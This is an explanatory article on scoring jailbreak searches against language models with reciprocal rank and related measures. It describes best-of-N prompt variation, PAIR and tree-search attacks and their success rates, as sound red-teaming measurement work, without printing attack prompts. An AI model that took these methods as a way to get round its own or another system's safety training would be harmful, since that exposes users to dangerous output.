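# Reciprocal rank as a score for jailbreak search, and the harmful outputs it leaves uncounted

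## Red-team search, ranked lists and the reciprocal rank

Reciprocal rank is a score for an ordered list of right and wrong items. It equals one divided by the position of the first right item, so a list scores 1 if its first right item is in first place and 0.25 if it is in fourth. A list with no right items scores 0. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have used reciprocal rank since the 1990s.

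The same arithmetic applies to a newer kind of list, which comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. People who test the safety of large language models often give a model the same harmful request many times, producing a sequence of completions of which a few or many are harmful. A prompt that gets a model past its safety training is called a jailbreak. In a red-team list, the "right" item is the harmful completion.

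### How a best-of-N search works

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-N, which *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced as an attack on language models. The tester picks a request that the model ought to refuse and sets a budget, N, which is the maximum number of attempts at that request. An attempt is one prompt and the model's one completion. Before each attempt, the search program makes small random changes to the form of the prompt, keeping its meaning recognisable. A judge (a person, or another model working as a classifier) then labels the completion harmful or not, and a completion labelled harmful is a hit. The search goes on to the next request at the first hit. Without a hit, it keeps trying until the budget runs out.

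The loop needs no access to the model's internals, and no attempt builds on the one before it. It works by chance, because a model chooses its words partly at random and the changes to the prompt add more variation. Hughes and colleagues ran the search on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then reviewed everything it had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain form. It gave harmful answers to 41% of them with 100 varied attempts per request, and to 78% with 10,000.

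All this assumes that the N attempts differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a case where they barely did. The attack used one fixed prompt per request, and the target ran with a fixed random seed at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. A hundred draws then differed only through small variations in how the server batched its work. A position in such a list means very little, because the list is nearly a hundred copies of one attempt.

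Papers on longer conversations also count several messages as one attempt. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), an attempt is a whole conversation, and the standard score depends only on the model's last reply, though the paper also defines a version that counts every turn. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, test agents (models that can use software tools) and count complete strategies, each up to ten turns long. A first success in third place could therefore come after three messages or after thirty.

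### Three ways to order the list

Reciprocal rank requires a ranked list, and a set of completions can be ranked in at least three ways. Scores from different rankings aren't comparable, because the same position means something different in each.

The obvious way to order the attempts is chronologically. The first-hit rank, R, is then the number of queries up to and including the first hit, so R = 3 means that the attacker failed twice and succeeded on the third try. R depends partly on luck, since a second run with fresh random changes might give 1 or 20. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by redrawing the recorded attempts in random order a hundred times and averaging the results.

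Attempts can also be sorted by harmfulness, worst first, for human readers. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, produces material of this kind. An auditor agent converses with the tested model, a judge model scores each transcript on several safety dimensions, and the most concerning transcripts go to human reviewers. If a reviewer reads down from the top and decides what is really harmful, R = 3 means two false alarms and then a genuine case. That is informative about the scoring model and the reviewer's time, but it's nearly useless as a measure of how hard the tested model was to break, because the genuine case could have come from the third attempt or the nine-thousandth. If one classifier does both the sorting and the labelling, every hit goes to the top of the list, so R is 1 whenever there is a hit, and the reciprocal rank shows only whether there was one.

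The last ordering sorts completions by the probability the tested model assigns them, from most to least likely. R = 3 then means that the two most likely completions on the list are harmless and the third is harmful. For a given list, R does not depend on the order in which the completions were drawn. In practice, nobody can list every possible completion, and length alone lowers a text's probability, so a raw sort tends to place short refusals above detailed answers. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) handles the length problem by setting a likelihood threshold that depends on response length, then tests whether any harmful response exists above it. This test uses the same ordering but does not measure rank.

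A reward model, a second model trained to score completions by how good people would find them, can do the sorting instead. R = 3 then means that the reward model scored two harmless completions above the harmful one. Users of a product that shows only the top-scored completion would not have seen the harmful one.

Jailbreak papers work almost entirely with the order of attempts, so that is the natural reading of "first-hit rank" when nobody specifies another.

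### Reciprocal rank and its mean

For a single request the reciprocal rank, RR, is 1/R, or 0 if the search finds no hit within the budget. The mean reciprocal rank, MRR, is the average over all the requests in the test:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RR}_i$$

where n is the number of requests. Take three of them. The first yields a hit on the first attempt, the second on the fourth, and the third never does. Their reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the MRR is 1.25/3, or about 0.42.

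Designers of search engines want a high MRR. In red-teaming, a high MRR is good for the attacker and bad for the model, because the search is for a harmful completion. An MRR of 1 means that the attacker succeeded on the first attempt for every request in the test, and an MRR of 0 means that the attacker used the whole budget on every request without succeeding.

The score falls steeply at the top of the list and hardly at all further down. Moving the first hit from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. If the first hit comes at attempt 10,000 instead of attempt 100, the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts, but the reciprocal rank drops only from 0.01 to 0.0001, a difference too small to notice in most averages.

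### Where the score came from

The steepness made sense for the people who devised it. Cooper (1968), in *Expected search length*, proposed rating a document-retrieval system by the number of irrelevant documents a person should expect to go through before finding as many relevant ones as they want. For someone who wants exactly one, that number is one less than the position of the first relevant document. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, traces reciprocal rank back to this case.

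Evaluators moved from the position to its reciprocal at TREC-5, in 1996. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a series of shared tests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One task that year was to find a single half-remembered document in the 1994 volume of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Systems searched a clean copy and two scanned copies with character error rates of about 5% and 20%. Paul Kantor and Ellen Voorhees reported on the task in the NIST proceedings. Each system returned its top 1,000 documents for each of 49 topics, and a system that missed the target got a nominal rank of 2,000.

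That nominal rank distorted the plain average, because the largest contributions came from documents that a system had failed to find, whose rank the organisers had made up. The reciprocal, with misses set to 0, avoids this problem. It penalises a miss, barely distinguishes rank 750 from rank 900, and always lies between 0 and 1, so a reader can interpret it without knowing how long the lists were. Diaz also interprets the reciprocal as a model of the impatience of a person scanning for one item.

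Three years later TREC-8 used the same score for question answering. NIST's *Question Answering Track* describes the task as returning up to five ranked answers to each of 200 short factual questions. A companion slide, NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, notes that the score has only six possible values per question (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0) and gives "no credit for multiple correct answers".

Reciprocal rank ignores everything after the first correct result, which mattered little in either task. The Federal Register search had only one right document, so the reciprocal rank equalled average precision, a standard measure that takes every relevant document into account. In question answering, a second correct answer to a factual question adds little to the first. Later hits matter more in a red-team list, but a list with one harmful completion in ten and a list with nine both score 1 if the first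 completion in each is harmful.

### The relatives in jailbreak papers

Jailbreak papers rarely, if ever, report reciprocal rank by name. They mostly report two related measures, whether the search found a successful jailbreak and how long it took to find one.

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of requests with at least one hit in N attempts. Papers that write plain "ASR" often mean ASR@1, which allows one attempt per request. In the three-request example, ASR@1 is 33% and ASR@4 is 67%, and the rate stays at 67% with larger budgets until an attempt on the third request succeeds. ASR@N does not depend on the order of attempts within the budget, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats N attempts in sequence as equivalent to N in parallel. Reciprocal rank does depend on the order, but the mean reciprocal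 rank (MRR) is a weighted sum of the ASR values at every budget from 1 to N, with half the weight on ASR@1 when N is larger than 1.

An ASR is close to meaningless without the number of attempts, N. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) considers an attack that counts as successful if any of 392 attempts succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will then succeed at least once about 98% of the time. Comparing that figure with a one-attempt baseline is, in the paper's analogy, like comparing two-year survival under a treatment with three-year survival without it.

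There is a second trap in the word "rate". As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, the common formula gives a fraction of requests and not a fraction of responses. The share of requests with at least one hit in the full budget is a scenario-level rate. Hits divided by all attempts is an attempt-level rate, and it can be far lower. Suppose the testers in the example had made ten attempts at every request without stopping, and the judge had found six hits for the first request, one for the second and none for the third. The scenario-level rate would be two in three, or 67%. The attempt-level rate would be seven in thirty, or 23%. (A search that stops at its first hit never collects the data for the second figure.)

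The other relative is the average number of queries to the first success, and here everything turns on what to do with a request that never succeeds. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, assign it the full budget. With a budget of ten, the three requests come out like this:

| Request | First-hit rank | Reciprocal rank | Hit within 10 attempts | Queries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
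| First | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 0.25 | yes | 4 |
| Third | none | 0 | no | 10 |
| Average | | 0.42 | 67% | 5 |

If the budget rises to 100 and the third request still fails, the average query count rises from 5 to 35 while the MRR stays at 0.42. This is a milder form of the problem with the nominal rank of 2,000, because Wen and colleagues give every attack method the same budget, so comparisons within one experiment are fair. But the count can still mostly reflect the failures. Their method, which chooses among a library of prompt-rewriting procedures, succeeded on 13.9% of the requests in the AdvBench test set against GPT-5.4, with an average of 9.12 queries out of a possible 10. Failed requests account for about 8.6 of those 9.12. The successful requests took about 3.7 queries on average, which is fairly quick but not apparent from the overall average. Given those averages,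 the MRR for the same run must lie between 0.04 and 0.10.

*Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median queries-to-first-success over only those requests with at least one success. An attack that immediately breaks a few easy requests and fails on the rest will look very fast on that measure, so the median should be reported with the success rate.

Talokar and colleagues use a score closer to reciprocal rank. They treat the first-hit rank as a waiting time, as in survival analysis, and set it to infinity if the budget runs out without a hit. They then compute the share of requests broken within the first s strategies, for each s, which gives a "discovery curve". The sum of the curve's values is the score, called the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. With a budget of ten, a request broken at rank R adds 11 − R to the total before averaging, so a first hit at rank 1 adds 10, one at rank 4 adds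 7, and a failure adds 0. Reciprocal rank also gives a failure zero, but here the credit falls in equal steps, so a first hit at rank 4 keeps 70% of the full value, compared with 25% under reciprocal rank.

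## What the score measures when a model is sampled repeatedly

Suppose that every attempt on a request has the same chance, p, of producing a hit, and that no attempt affects any other. The first hit comes at position r if the attacker misses r − 1 times and then succeeds, which has probability

$$P(R = r) = (1-p)^{r-1}\,p$$

This is the geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman et al., 2025) calls R the "time-to-unsafe-sampling" and points out that, under these assumptions, each value of p corresponds to a different distribution of R, so a tester who knew the whole distribution would know p. But a search that stops at its first hit gives only one draw from that distribution per request, and the reciprocal rank is computed from that draw.

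### The expected score for one request

If the budget is unlimited, the average reciprocal rank over many runs is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{R}\right] = \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} \frac{p\,(1-p)^{r-1}}{r} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p}$$

The last step uses the series −ln p = (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … and so on. Some values:

| Chance of a hit per attempt (p) | Average first-hit rank | Expected reciprocal rank | Expected reciprocal rank ÷ p |
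|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.256 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.693 | 1.4 |

The score rises with p, but not in proportion. A model with p = 1% is ten times harder to break than one with p = 10%, but its score is only about five and a half times lower.

The last column matters because people may read 1/R as an estimate of p. They have good reason to, since 1/R is the maximum-likelihood estimate of p from the first hit alone. If the first hit came at position r, this estimate is the value of p that makes that result most probable, so it maximises p(1−p)^(r−1). The logarithm of that expression has the derivative 1/p − (r−1)/(1−p), which is zero at p = 1/r.

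It's also biased upward, and badly so for a model that rarely fails. At p = 1% the estimate averages 4.7 times the true value. The first term of the sum above shows why: runs that hit on the first attempt contribute p × 1, which is already the right answer, and every later hit adds to it. Most runs at p = 1% come nowhere near the average. The median first-hit rank is 69, for a reciprocal rank of 0.014, and the average is much higher because one run in a hundred scores a full 1. (Testers can remove the bias by sampling past the first hit.)

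A budget of N attempts cuts the sum off at N and lowers the expected score. At p = 1%, the expected score is 0.010 with one attempt, 0.029 with ten, 0.044 with a hundred and 0.047 with no limit. MRRs measured with budgets of 5 and 50 are therefore not quite comparable, though the budget affects MRR far less than it affects ASR@N, which rises from 1% to 63% between one attempt and a hundred.

### How much each budget counts

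The weights that MRR puts on the ASR values at different budgets follow from a little algebra. Because 1/(n(n+1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), adding up such terms from n = R to N − 1 leaves only 1/R − 1/N. For any request with a first hit inside the budget, then,

$$\frac{1}{R} = \sum_{n=R}^{N-1} \frac{1}{n(n+1)} + \frac{1}{N}$$

The sum includes the term for n only if the attacker has a hit by attempt n. Averaging over requests and runs turns "has a hit by attempt n" into ASR@n, which gives

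$$E[\mathrm{RR}] = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \frac{\mathrm{ASR@}n}{n(n+1)} + \frac{\mathrm{ASR@}N}{N}$$

This holds for any search at all. It doesn't need independent attempts, or the same p on every request.

The weights are 1/2 for a budget of one attempt, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three, and so on. In a long search, budgets of one to ten attempts together have 10/11 of the weight, or about 91%. All budgets above 100 together have 1/101, or about 1%, whether the search stops at 1,000 attempts or at a million.

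*System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility* (Carterette, 2011) derives these weights from a model of people reading search results, in which a reader gives up with some fixed probability after each result. If that probability is unknown and we average evenly over every value from 0 to 1, the chance of stopping at result n is 1/(n(n+1)). The reciprocal rank of a red-team list is then the chance that an attacker with this random amount of patience keeps trying until the first hit. Half of such attackers quit after one attempt, and only one in 101 makes more than a hundred. That may be a fair assumption about bored people typing into a chat window, but it's a bad one about someone who has written a script to make the attempts.

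With these weights, many successful jailbreaks can add very little to the score. In the best-of-N test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37% of the requests first produced a jailbreak after the hundredth attempt, and together they add less than 0.004 to the MRR. Hughes and colleagues found that 53% to 71% of the eventual jailbreaks on Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, but only 22% to 30% of those on Gemini models did. Most of the Gemini jailbreaks therefore fall in the range that has 1% of the weight.

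The same thing can happen without any jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test of 50 plainly worded harmful requests on Llama 2, an older open-weight model. A judge model applying StrongREJECT, a published rubric for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, found no hits when each request was sent once. In a separate run with 100 answers to each unchanged request, it found at least one hit for half of the requests. If p were the same for every request, it would be about 0.7%, and the MRR over 100 attempts would be about 0.03. Few readers would guess from that score that half the requests had produced a hit, so MRR is a poor guide to what an attacker can get by repeating a request.

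A score can take speed into account without discounting late successes as heavily as MRR does. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) penalize extra calls to the model, on the grounds that each call gives the model's operator another chance to notice the attack. A success after K extra calls scores 1 − 0.2(K/L)², where L is the maximum number of extra calls, and a failure scores 0. If L is 20, a success on the second call scores 0.9995 and a success on the last call scores 0.8, while their reciprocal ranks are 0.5 and 0.048. Menon and Cheng's score therefore stays close to the plain success rate over the full budget, whereas MRR is weighted heavily towards the success rate for a single attempt.

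### The hit count and the first-hit rank

A tester who makes all M planned attempts, instead of stopping at the first hit, also learns the hit count, k. Under the assumptions above, any particular sequence with k hits and M − k misses has probability

$$p^{k}(1-p)^{M-k}$$

and the order of the hits doesn't appear in it. Once the tester knows k, the order adds nothing to what the list can reveal about p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* makes use of this: its estimate for each request depends only on the numbers of hits and misses.

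Reciprocal rank depends only on where the first hit happened to fall, so it is a noisy reading of k. The k hits divide the M − k misses into k + 1 gaps (before the first hit, between hits and after the last). In a random order the gaps are equally long on average, so the expected number of misses before the first hit is (M − k)/(k + 1). The first hit comes one place later:

$$E[R] = \frac{M-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{M+1}{k+1}$$

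If k of 100 stored attempts are hits and the attempts are put in random order, the expected rank of the first hit is 101/(k + 1), which is 50.5 for one hit and about 9.2 for ten. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses this formula to calculate its queries-to-first-success figures from k instead of recording when the first hit arrived, so the figures don't depend on the order in which the attempts happened to be sampled.

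Reciprocal rank depends a lot on luck. If 100 attempts with ten hits are shuffled, 10% of shuffles give a reciprocal rank of 1 and another 9.5% give one below 0.05, though the model hasn't changed. A request with one hit in 100 attempts gets a higher reciprocal rank than a request with ten about 8% of the time.

Averaging over many requests makes the MRR more precise, but it uses attempts inefficiently. With 100 requests at p = 1%, the standard error of the MRR is about 25% of its value, and the searches take 100 attempts each on average, or about 10,000 in all. If a tester spent those 10,000 attempts on fixed lists of 100 and counted the hits, the standard error of the estimate of p would be about 10% of p.

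### Two models with the same MRR

So far p has been the same for every request. In practice some requests are much easier to break than others, and MRR combines how many requests are breakable with how easily each one breaks.

A hypothetical model X always gives a harmful completion for half the requests and never does for the other half. A second hypothetical model, Y, has a 28.5% chance of giving one on each attempt, whatever the request.

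| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ASR@1 | 50% | 28.5% |
| ASR@2 | 50% | 49% |
| ASR@3 | 50% | 63% |
| ASR@10 | 50% | 97% |
| Attempt-level rate | 50% | 28.5% |

Someone who asks once is more likely to get a harmful answer from X, but someone willing to ask three times is more likely to get one from Y. After ten attempts, Y has given a harmful answer to almost every prompt in the test set, while X has done so for only half. The MRRs match because the result at a single attempt, where X leads by 21.5 points, has half the total weight, which is enough to cancel Y's lead at every budget from three upwards. The developers would also have different problems to fix, since X fails to refuse a fixed set of prompts that one pass through the test set would find, while Y's refusals are unreliable across the whole set.

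X and Y are the two extreme cases for this MRR. The expected reciprocal rank rises with p, but more slowly as p grows, so for a given average p, the MRR is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when each request's p is either 0 or 1. With independent attempts and an ample budget, an MRR of 0.50 can come from any attempt-level rate from 28.5% to 50%.

Changing the sampling temperature can move a real model between these patterns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports repeated sampling of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Close to temperature zero, each prompt either works or doesn't, as with X. At higher temperatures, more prompts work some of the time, which is closer to Y. A one-attempt test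 would barely show the change, but an attacker who can make many attempts would benefit from it.

The ranking of attacks can reverse in the same way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fits a curve to the spread of p to predict results at larger budgets. It reports that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than a rival attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Budgets below 15 have 93% of the weight in MRR, so MRR would probably rank ADV-LLM higher.

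MRR is more useful than ASR@N for comparing attacks when the budget is large enough to break nearly every request, because ASR@N then differs little between them. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, two attacks on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B broke 95% and 89% of requests within 100 attempts, so their ASR@100 scores are close. But one succeeded on 50% of its attempts and the other on 11%. If the attempts were independent, the MRR must be at least 0.50 for the faster attack and at most 0.28 for the slower one, however p varies between requests.

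### When attempts are not independent

Many attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker, often another language model, reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt. The chance of success then changes between attempts. It rises if the attacker learns something useful, and it can fall if the operator notices the repeated queries and steps in. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that the usual formula for the chance of success within K attempts, 1 − (1−p)^K, may not describe such attacks.

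The first-hit rank is still well defined, as Davidov and colleagues stress, and MRR is still the same weighted sum of ASR values. But 1/R no longer estimates p, because there is no single p to estimate. The hit count k also no longer contains all the information. If an adaptive search misses forty times and then hits ten times in a row, the order suggests that the attacker found something that works, which k alone would not show.

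Attempts can also be too similar, as in the fixed-prompt, fixed-seed search in *Depth, Not Breadth*. If every attempt repeats the first, all of them succeed or all of them fail, so ASR@1, ASR@100 and MRR are equal and any model looks like model X. When Hughes and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 500 times at temperature zero, the success rate was barely higher than for a single request. A tester who saw only that flat curve might conclude that the model resists persistence, but nearly identical attempts barely test for that.

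*Depth, Not Breadth* recommends, as a check, counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median. In its main corrected runs, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low median can indicate a fault but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks a request will return the same stock refusal every time.

### How early adaptive attacks succeed

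The heavy weight on small budgets would do little harm if adaptive attackers nearly always succeeded in their first few attempts. Several 2026 studies found early success, but none resolves the question for long searches.

The largest study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. The first step produced a little over half of the successes: 247 of 477 against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the confirmed counts Franco gives elsewhere for the same attack, 393 and 685. A success at the first step doesn't necessarily have a first-hit rank of 1, because one step can send several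 prompts.

Franco concludes that further refinement has diminishing returns, and the results support this over the three steps the search allowed. Against Fable 5, the first step succeeded on about 3.2% of requests, and each of the next two succeeded on about 1.5% of those remaining, on average. But a falling rate doesn't show that the attacker learned nothing from the refusals. The easiest requests succeed first, so later steps are left with harder ones, and the rate would fall even if every attempt were independent.

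Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, report even earlier success for an attacker model they trained to use persuasion over several turns of conversation. Among successful conversations, the average turn of the first success was between 1.20 and 1.37, and the median was 1. This is partly because the training reward for a success at turn t was scaled by 1/t, the reciprocal rank, which favored early success. The averages also leave out failed conversations.

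*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) directly compared adapting an attack with starting again. An attacker model that could see its own history had ten turns to break a target, with 20 runs on each of 100 requests. From the share of runs that succeeded on the first turn, p, the paper calculated how often ten independent repeats of that turn would succeed at least once. This rate was higher than the adaptive procedure's, so for that attacker the independent model describes the stronger attack. The result is more convincing because estimating p from only 20 runs and putting it into 1 − (1−p)^10 tends to understate what repetition would achieve.

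Menon and Cheng ran PAIR for 20 rounds. In this attack, one model keeps revising a prompt in response to another's replies. PAIR's discounted scores against three models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, exactly four-fifths of its success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. That is the largest discount the formula allows. PAIR used all 20 rounds in these experiments, so the score counted every success as if it came in the last round, and readers can't tell from these figures when the first success occurred.

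Franco's tree search stopped after three steps and the Gemini test after ten turns, so neither shows how many more requests would succeed in the hundredth or thousandth round. Best-of-N has been run that long, and on the Gemini models at least 70% of its successes came after the hundredth attempt.

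## What the score ignores after the first hit, and for whom that matters

A tester who keeps going after the first hit collects more completions, and none of them can change the reciprocal rank. Suppose that three models each get ten attempts at the same request, with these results:

| List | Ranks of the hits | Hit count | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 |
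| C | 2 to 10 | 9 | 0.5 |

The model behind A gets the same score as one that gave a harmful answer every time, and it looks worse than the model behind C, which gave one harmless answer and then nine harmful ones.

Part of the problem is that the score depends on luck. If the attempts were independent, their order is arbitrary and the tester can shuffle each list. A then beats C in only one pair of shuffles in a hundred, and the average reciprocal ranks are 1 for B, 0.95 for C and 0.29 for A, which is a sensible order. But shuffling requires the complete lists, and a tester who has those already knows the hit counts. Shuffling also makes no sense for an adaptive search, where later attempts depend on earlier ones.

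### How ties build up at the top

A and B are an extreme case of something common. Diaz works out how many different lists share a reciprocal rank. If k of M attempts are hits and the first hit is at rank r, the other k − 1 hits can fall anywhere in the M − r places below it. The number of ways to arrange them is

$$\binom{M-r}{k-1}$$

and every one of those lists scores 1/r. With three hits in ten attempts there are 120 possible lists. The first hit is at rank 1 in 36 of them, at rank 2 in 28, at rank 3 in 21, and so on down to a single list with its first hit at rank 8. So 120 different lists share eight scores, and 30% of them get the maximum.

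Dividing the count by the number of all possible lists gives the chance that a randomly ordered list ties with one whose first hit is at rank r:

$$\frac{\binom{M-r}{k-1}}{\binom{M}{k}}$$

The preprint of Diaz's paper misprints this formula. The numerator has m, the number of hits, where it should have m − 1. In the example, the misprinted formula gives 70% for rank 1, which is the chance that the first hit comes *later* than rank 1. The version published in the workshop proceedings has the correct formula.

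A randomly ordered list of M outputs with k hits has a k/M chance of a hit at rank 1, so more lists get the top score of 1 as hits become more common. Two randomly ordered lists of ten, with the same number of hits, have the same reciprocal rank 10% of the time if each has one hit, 20% if each has three, 35% if each has five and 82% if each has nine. Hits become more common when the model is weaker or the attack is stronger, so reciprocal rank is least able to separate bad models from worse ones when there are the most harmful outputs to count.

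Diaz found even more ties among real search systems. On the document-ranking task of TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, 81% of pairs of rankings for the same query had the same reciprocal rank. Across the other 17 benchmarks, the figure ranged from 15% to 74%. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for jailbreaks, since engineers build search systems to put a good result first. But the 2021 task had about 190 relevant documents per query, and a strong attack on a weak model similarly produces many successes per request. An attack that succeeds on half of its attempts will score 1 on roughly half of the requests.

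### Breaking a tie with the second hit

Diaz's remedy is lexicographic precision, or lexiprecision. It compares the ranks of the first hits in two lists. If those tie, it compares the second hits, then the third, and stops at the first difference. If one list has hits at ranks 2, 4 and 10 and another has hits at 2, 8 and 9, the first list ranks higher because its second hit comes earlier, and the third hits aren't compared. To measure the difference, a tester can subtract the reciprocals of the ranks where the lists first differ, which here gives 1/4 − 1/8, or 1/8.

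Diaz compares rankings of the same documents, so both contain the same relevant items. But in red-teaming, each model produces its own completions, so one list may have more hits than another. The tester needs a rule for the missing hits, and the natural one is to place them after all the real attempts. B then ranks above A, because B has a second hit at rank 2 and A has no second hit.

On the 2021 task, lexiprecision cut the share of ties from 81% to 0.2%, but the share of system pairs with a statistically significant difference rose only from 4.5% to 6.4%, using the version of lexiprecision that subtracts reciprocals. That share rose on 15 of the 18 benchmarks and fell slightly on two. So most of the ties had concealed differences that were too small or too inconsistent to establish which system was better overall.

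Lexiprecision still ranks A above C, because Diaz designed it only to break ties in reciprocal rank. A's hit at rank 1 therefore outweighs all nine of C's. A tester who thinks C is plainly the worse result needs a score that gives credit for the number of hits.

Later hits are useful evidence even to someone who cares only about the first. In one experiment, Diaz left out the first relevant item in each ranking and used the remaining ones to predict which ranking had its first relevant item earlier. The predictions were right 59% to 93% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The same reasoning applies more strongly to independent attempts. Someone about to attack both models again should expect to break the one behind C sooner, whatever happened on the first attempt last time.

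### The attacker, the defender and the ordinary user

Whether the missing information matters depends on who will use the completions. Diaz imagines everyone who might type the same query. Some want one relevant document, some want several and some want them all. A person who wants three has to read as far as the third relevant document, which can't come before the first. Reciprocal rank therefore measures how well the ranking serves the best-off users, who want only one.

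Reciprocal rank still measures the best case if people differ in *which* documents they find useful. With three relevant documents, a person might find any of seven combinations useful. Four include the highest-ranked of the three, two have the second as their earliest, and one contains only the third. Diaz describes best-case evaluation as optimistic and suited to someone willing to take risks.

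In red-teaming, the best-off reader is an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can use any hit. What is best for this attacker is worst for the developer, so a measure that is optimistic for the reader is cautious for the developer. A developer who assumes that all attackers are like this will not overestimate how long a given search took to find a harmful answer. But the measure is cautious only about speed. It ignores how many harmful answers the attacker could get, which is one from the model behind A and ten from the model behind B.

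*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) takes the opposite approach and scores a ranking by its *last* relevant item. It applies the philosopher John Rawls's principle that we should judge an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off person. For a search engine, that is someone who needs every relevant document, or only the lowest-ranked of them. The simplest version of the score, called total search efficiency, is 1 divided by the rank of the last relevant item. It gives 1 for A and 0.1 for both B and C.

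A defender who must repair every failure is like the person who needs every document. Reading from the top, the defender has seen every failure in A after one completion, and every failure in B or C only after ten. But the rank of the last hit measures how much the defender must read, not how much they must repair. A list whose only hit is at rank 10 also scores 0.1, but has only one failure to fix. The number of hits (1 in A, 10 in B and 9 in C) is closer to the amount of repair work, though some hits may share a cause.

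The last-item score should also account for failures that the search didn't reach. Search systems usually return only the top of their ranking, so Diaz and colleagues had to decide where to place the relevant documents left out. They put them at the bottom of the whole collection, because placing them just below the end of the returned list would reward a system for returning very little. A defender can do the same with known failures. If an earlier audit found six and a new search reproduces three of them, at ranks 2, 3 and 8, the score should treat the other three as still to be found. Otherwise a developer could improve the score by running a shorter test.

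Ordinary users aren't searching for harmful answers. Suppose each receives one completion, drawn at random from the list. The chance that it is harmful is 10% for A, 100% for B and 90% for C, and the order has no effect. Reciprocal rank gives A and B the same score, although B would expose ten times as many people to harmful output. This calculation applies only if the completions came from prompts that ordinary people would send, because a list built from deliberately distorted prompts is weak evidence of the public's risk. An average over users can also hide a small group at much higher risk, which is one reason Diaz and colleagues look at the worst-off person separately.

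### When one answer is enough

In *An Evaluation Metric for the Task of Retrieving One Highly Relevant Document*, Sakai gives a reasonable argument for scoring only the first hit in web search. People are often satisfied with one relevant document because later ones may contain nothing new. Similarly, an attacker who asked for a fact and got it may have no use for nine paraphrases of it.

For red-teaming, the argument assumes that one answer is enough to complete the harm, that the attacker recognises that answer, and that the attacker then stops. If all three are true, A and B are equally bad and the tie is correct. Diaz accepts reciprocal rank, including its ties, wherever its assumptions fit the use.

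One answer is enough to complete some harms but not others. Diaz and colleagues describe a similar difference in legal and scientific searches, where sometimes a single "smoking gun" document settles the matter and sometimes a reader has to combine several. A working piece of malicious code is like the smoking gun, but a long technical project may need many answers, and in a campaign of fraud or harassment every additional message does more damage. The quality of an answer also matters. Sakai is concerned with finding one *highly* relevant document, but a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a partly useful answer from a complete one.

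An attacker who needs two harmful answers never gets them from list A, but gets them after two attempts in B and three in C, so the order of A and C reverses. This may matter less in a long search than in these examples. If the chance of a hit on each attempt stays at p, getting j hits takes j/p attempts on average. A model that takes ten times as many attempts to break once then also takes ten times as many to break repeatedly, and the first hit is a fair though noisy guide to both. The order changes when p changes during the search, for example because the operator closes the attacker's account after the first harmful answer, or because only one of the attacker's prompts works.

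For technical subjects, the weakest premise is that the attacker will recognise the right answer. A test has a judge to label the hits, but an attacker may not have one. It's easy to check whether code runs or a message is abusive, but expert advice is much harder to check, and people often ask for it because they aren't experts. They may throw away a correct answer or act on a wrong one.

Suppose an attacker recognises each hit with a fixed probability, and the score counts only the first hit they recognise. If they recognise half of the hits, the expected reciprocal ranks are 0.50 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.39 for C. A and B no longer tie, because A contains only one hit and the attacker misses it half the time. If they recognise one hit in five, the scores are 0.20, 0.39 and 0.24, so C also overtakes A. The later part of the list matters more to less expert attackers because they depend more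 on repeated hits.

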